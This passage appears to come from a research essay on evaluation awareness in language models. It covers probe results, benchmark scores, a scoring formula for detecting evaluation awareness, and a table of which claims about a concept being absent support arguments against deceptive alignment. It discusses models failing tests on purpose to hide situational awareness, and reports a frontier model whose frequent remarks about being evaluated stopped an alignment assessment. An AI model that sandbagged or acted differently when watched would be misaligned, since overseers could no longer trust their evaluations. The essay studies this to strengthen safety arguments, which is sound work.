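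Some small models clearly fail such tests. Manek asked models to classify the same 400 prompts, and the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got 49.2% right. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its accuracy is about 53%, so the model has almost no ability to tell tests from ordinary use when asked that question. Yet a linear probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.791. The failure is therefore poor evidence about what the model represents, though it is good evidence about what the model can report.

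However, it is not safe to judge a model by its size without testing it. The Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters got 77.0% right, more than any of the larger models. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 50.8%, but it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts, so its low score may be partly due to not following instructions.

The wording matters too. When Nayan and colleagues added a statement to the prompt that the model was being tested, 21 of 35 models became worse at recognising evaluations and 14 stayed the same or improved. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reduces the dependence on any one wording by asking several closed questions about each conversation. Its score is

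P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where K is the number of questions and each v is 1 if the answer is "evaluation" and 0 if it is "deployment". Three of the questions in its pool avoid mentioning evaluation, in case the word itself prompts a guess. For an inability argument, the relevant figure is the best result that anyone can get from the model, with clear instructions and worked examples, and with fine-tuning if the people who use the model will be able to fine-tune it.

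A model might also fail on purpose. This is far-fetched for a weak model, because hiding situational awareness would take the awareness that the model seems to lack. It is a more serious problem in strong models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated. Arguments from inability therefore work best when the model also fails comparable tasks that it has no reason to fail on purpose.

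### What each claim supports

All of this evidence applies only to the checkpoint tested (a saved copy of the weights), so it can't show that a concept is absent later in training. Heidari and colleagues followed two Olmo 3 models through several stages of training. In both base models, a linear probe could already separate tests from ordinary use, but it did clearly better after the models had learned from example conversations. In the smaller model, the share of answers with any sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. The probe's direction also changed (cosine similarity 0.72), so a probe from the earlier checkpoint might have missed some of the increase.

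This limit especially matters for the optimistic argument about deceptive alignment, which depends on the model not understanding its situation until its goals have formed. Supporting that argument would require running the same tests at many checkpoints and determining when the goals formed. Nobody can yet use probes for goals to determine when they formed.

The positive controls in the table should be about as hard to detect as X.

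| Claim of absence | Minimum evidence | What would overturn it | Does it support "cannot hold a goal about X"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes of a stated kind cannot decode X | An upper bound on accuracy, with enough data, several choices of labels and layers, inputs that should evoke X, and a positive control | A probe of that kind that succeeds on new data and does not rely on a correlate | No. The model may encode X in a form that these probes miss. |
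| The model did not learn X | The same probes do no better than on several untrained copies, but do detect something that training taught | A clear and repeatable advantage over the untrained copies | No. The model may use information that was available without training. |
| The model does not use X on these tasks | Erasure of X at every layer, checked with nonlinear probes, an upper bound on changed answers, and a positive control | A selective erasure that changes the answers, or a surviving copy of X | Partly. X probably does not guide the model on these tasks, but a goal could be dormant. |
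| The model cannot learn X quickly | No faster learning than in a similar model known to lack X, over several training settings and with a control concept | Much faster learning than in the reference model that the control concept does not explain | Partly. The model probably has no easily recovered concept of X, but it may store X in a form that training is slow to bring out. |
| The model cannot act on X | Failure on tasks that require X, despite help with the format, an explanation of X and fine-tuning | One reliable success with a better prompt, tools or more training | No. It supports the claim that the model cannot carry out a plan that depends on X. |
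| The model does not represent X | All of the evidence above, for the same model and a wide range of inputs | Strong evidence that the model encodes X and uses it | Yes, if a goal about X requires the concept. The model may still have a goal about a correlate of X. |
| The model will not represent X later | The same evidence at many checkpoints, and a reason to expect that further training will not teach X | X appears at any later checkpoint | Only this claim extends the conclusion to future versions of the model. |
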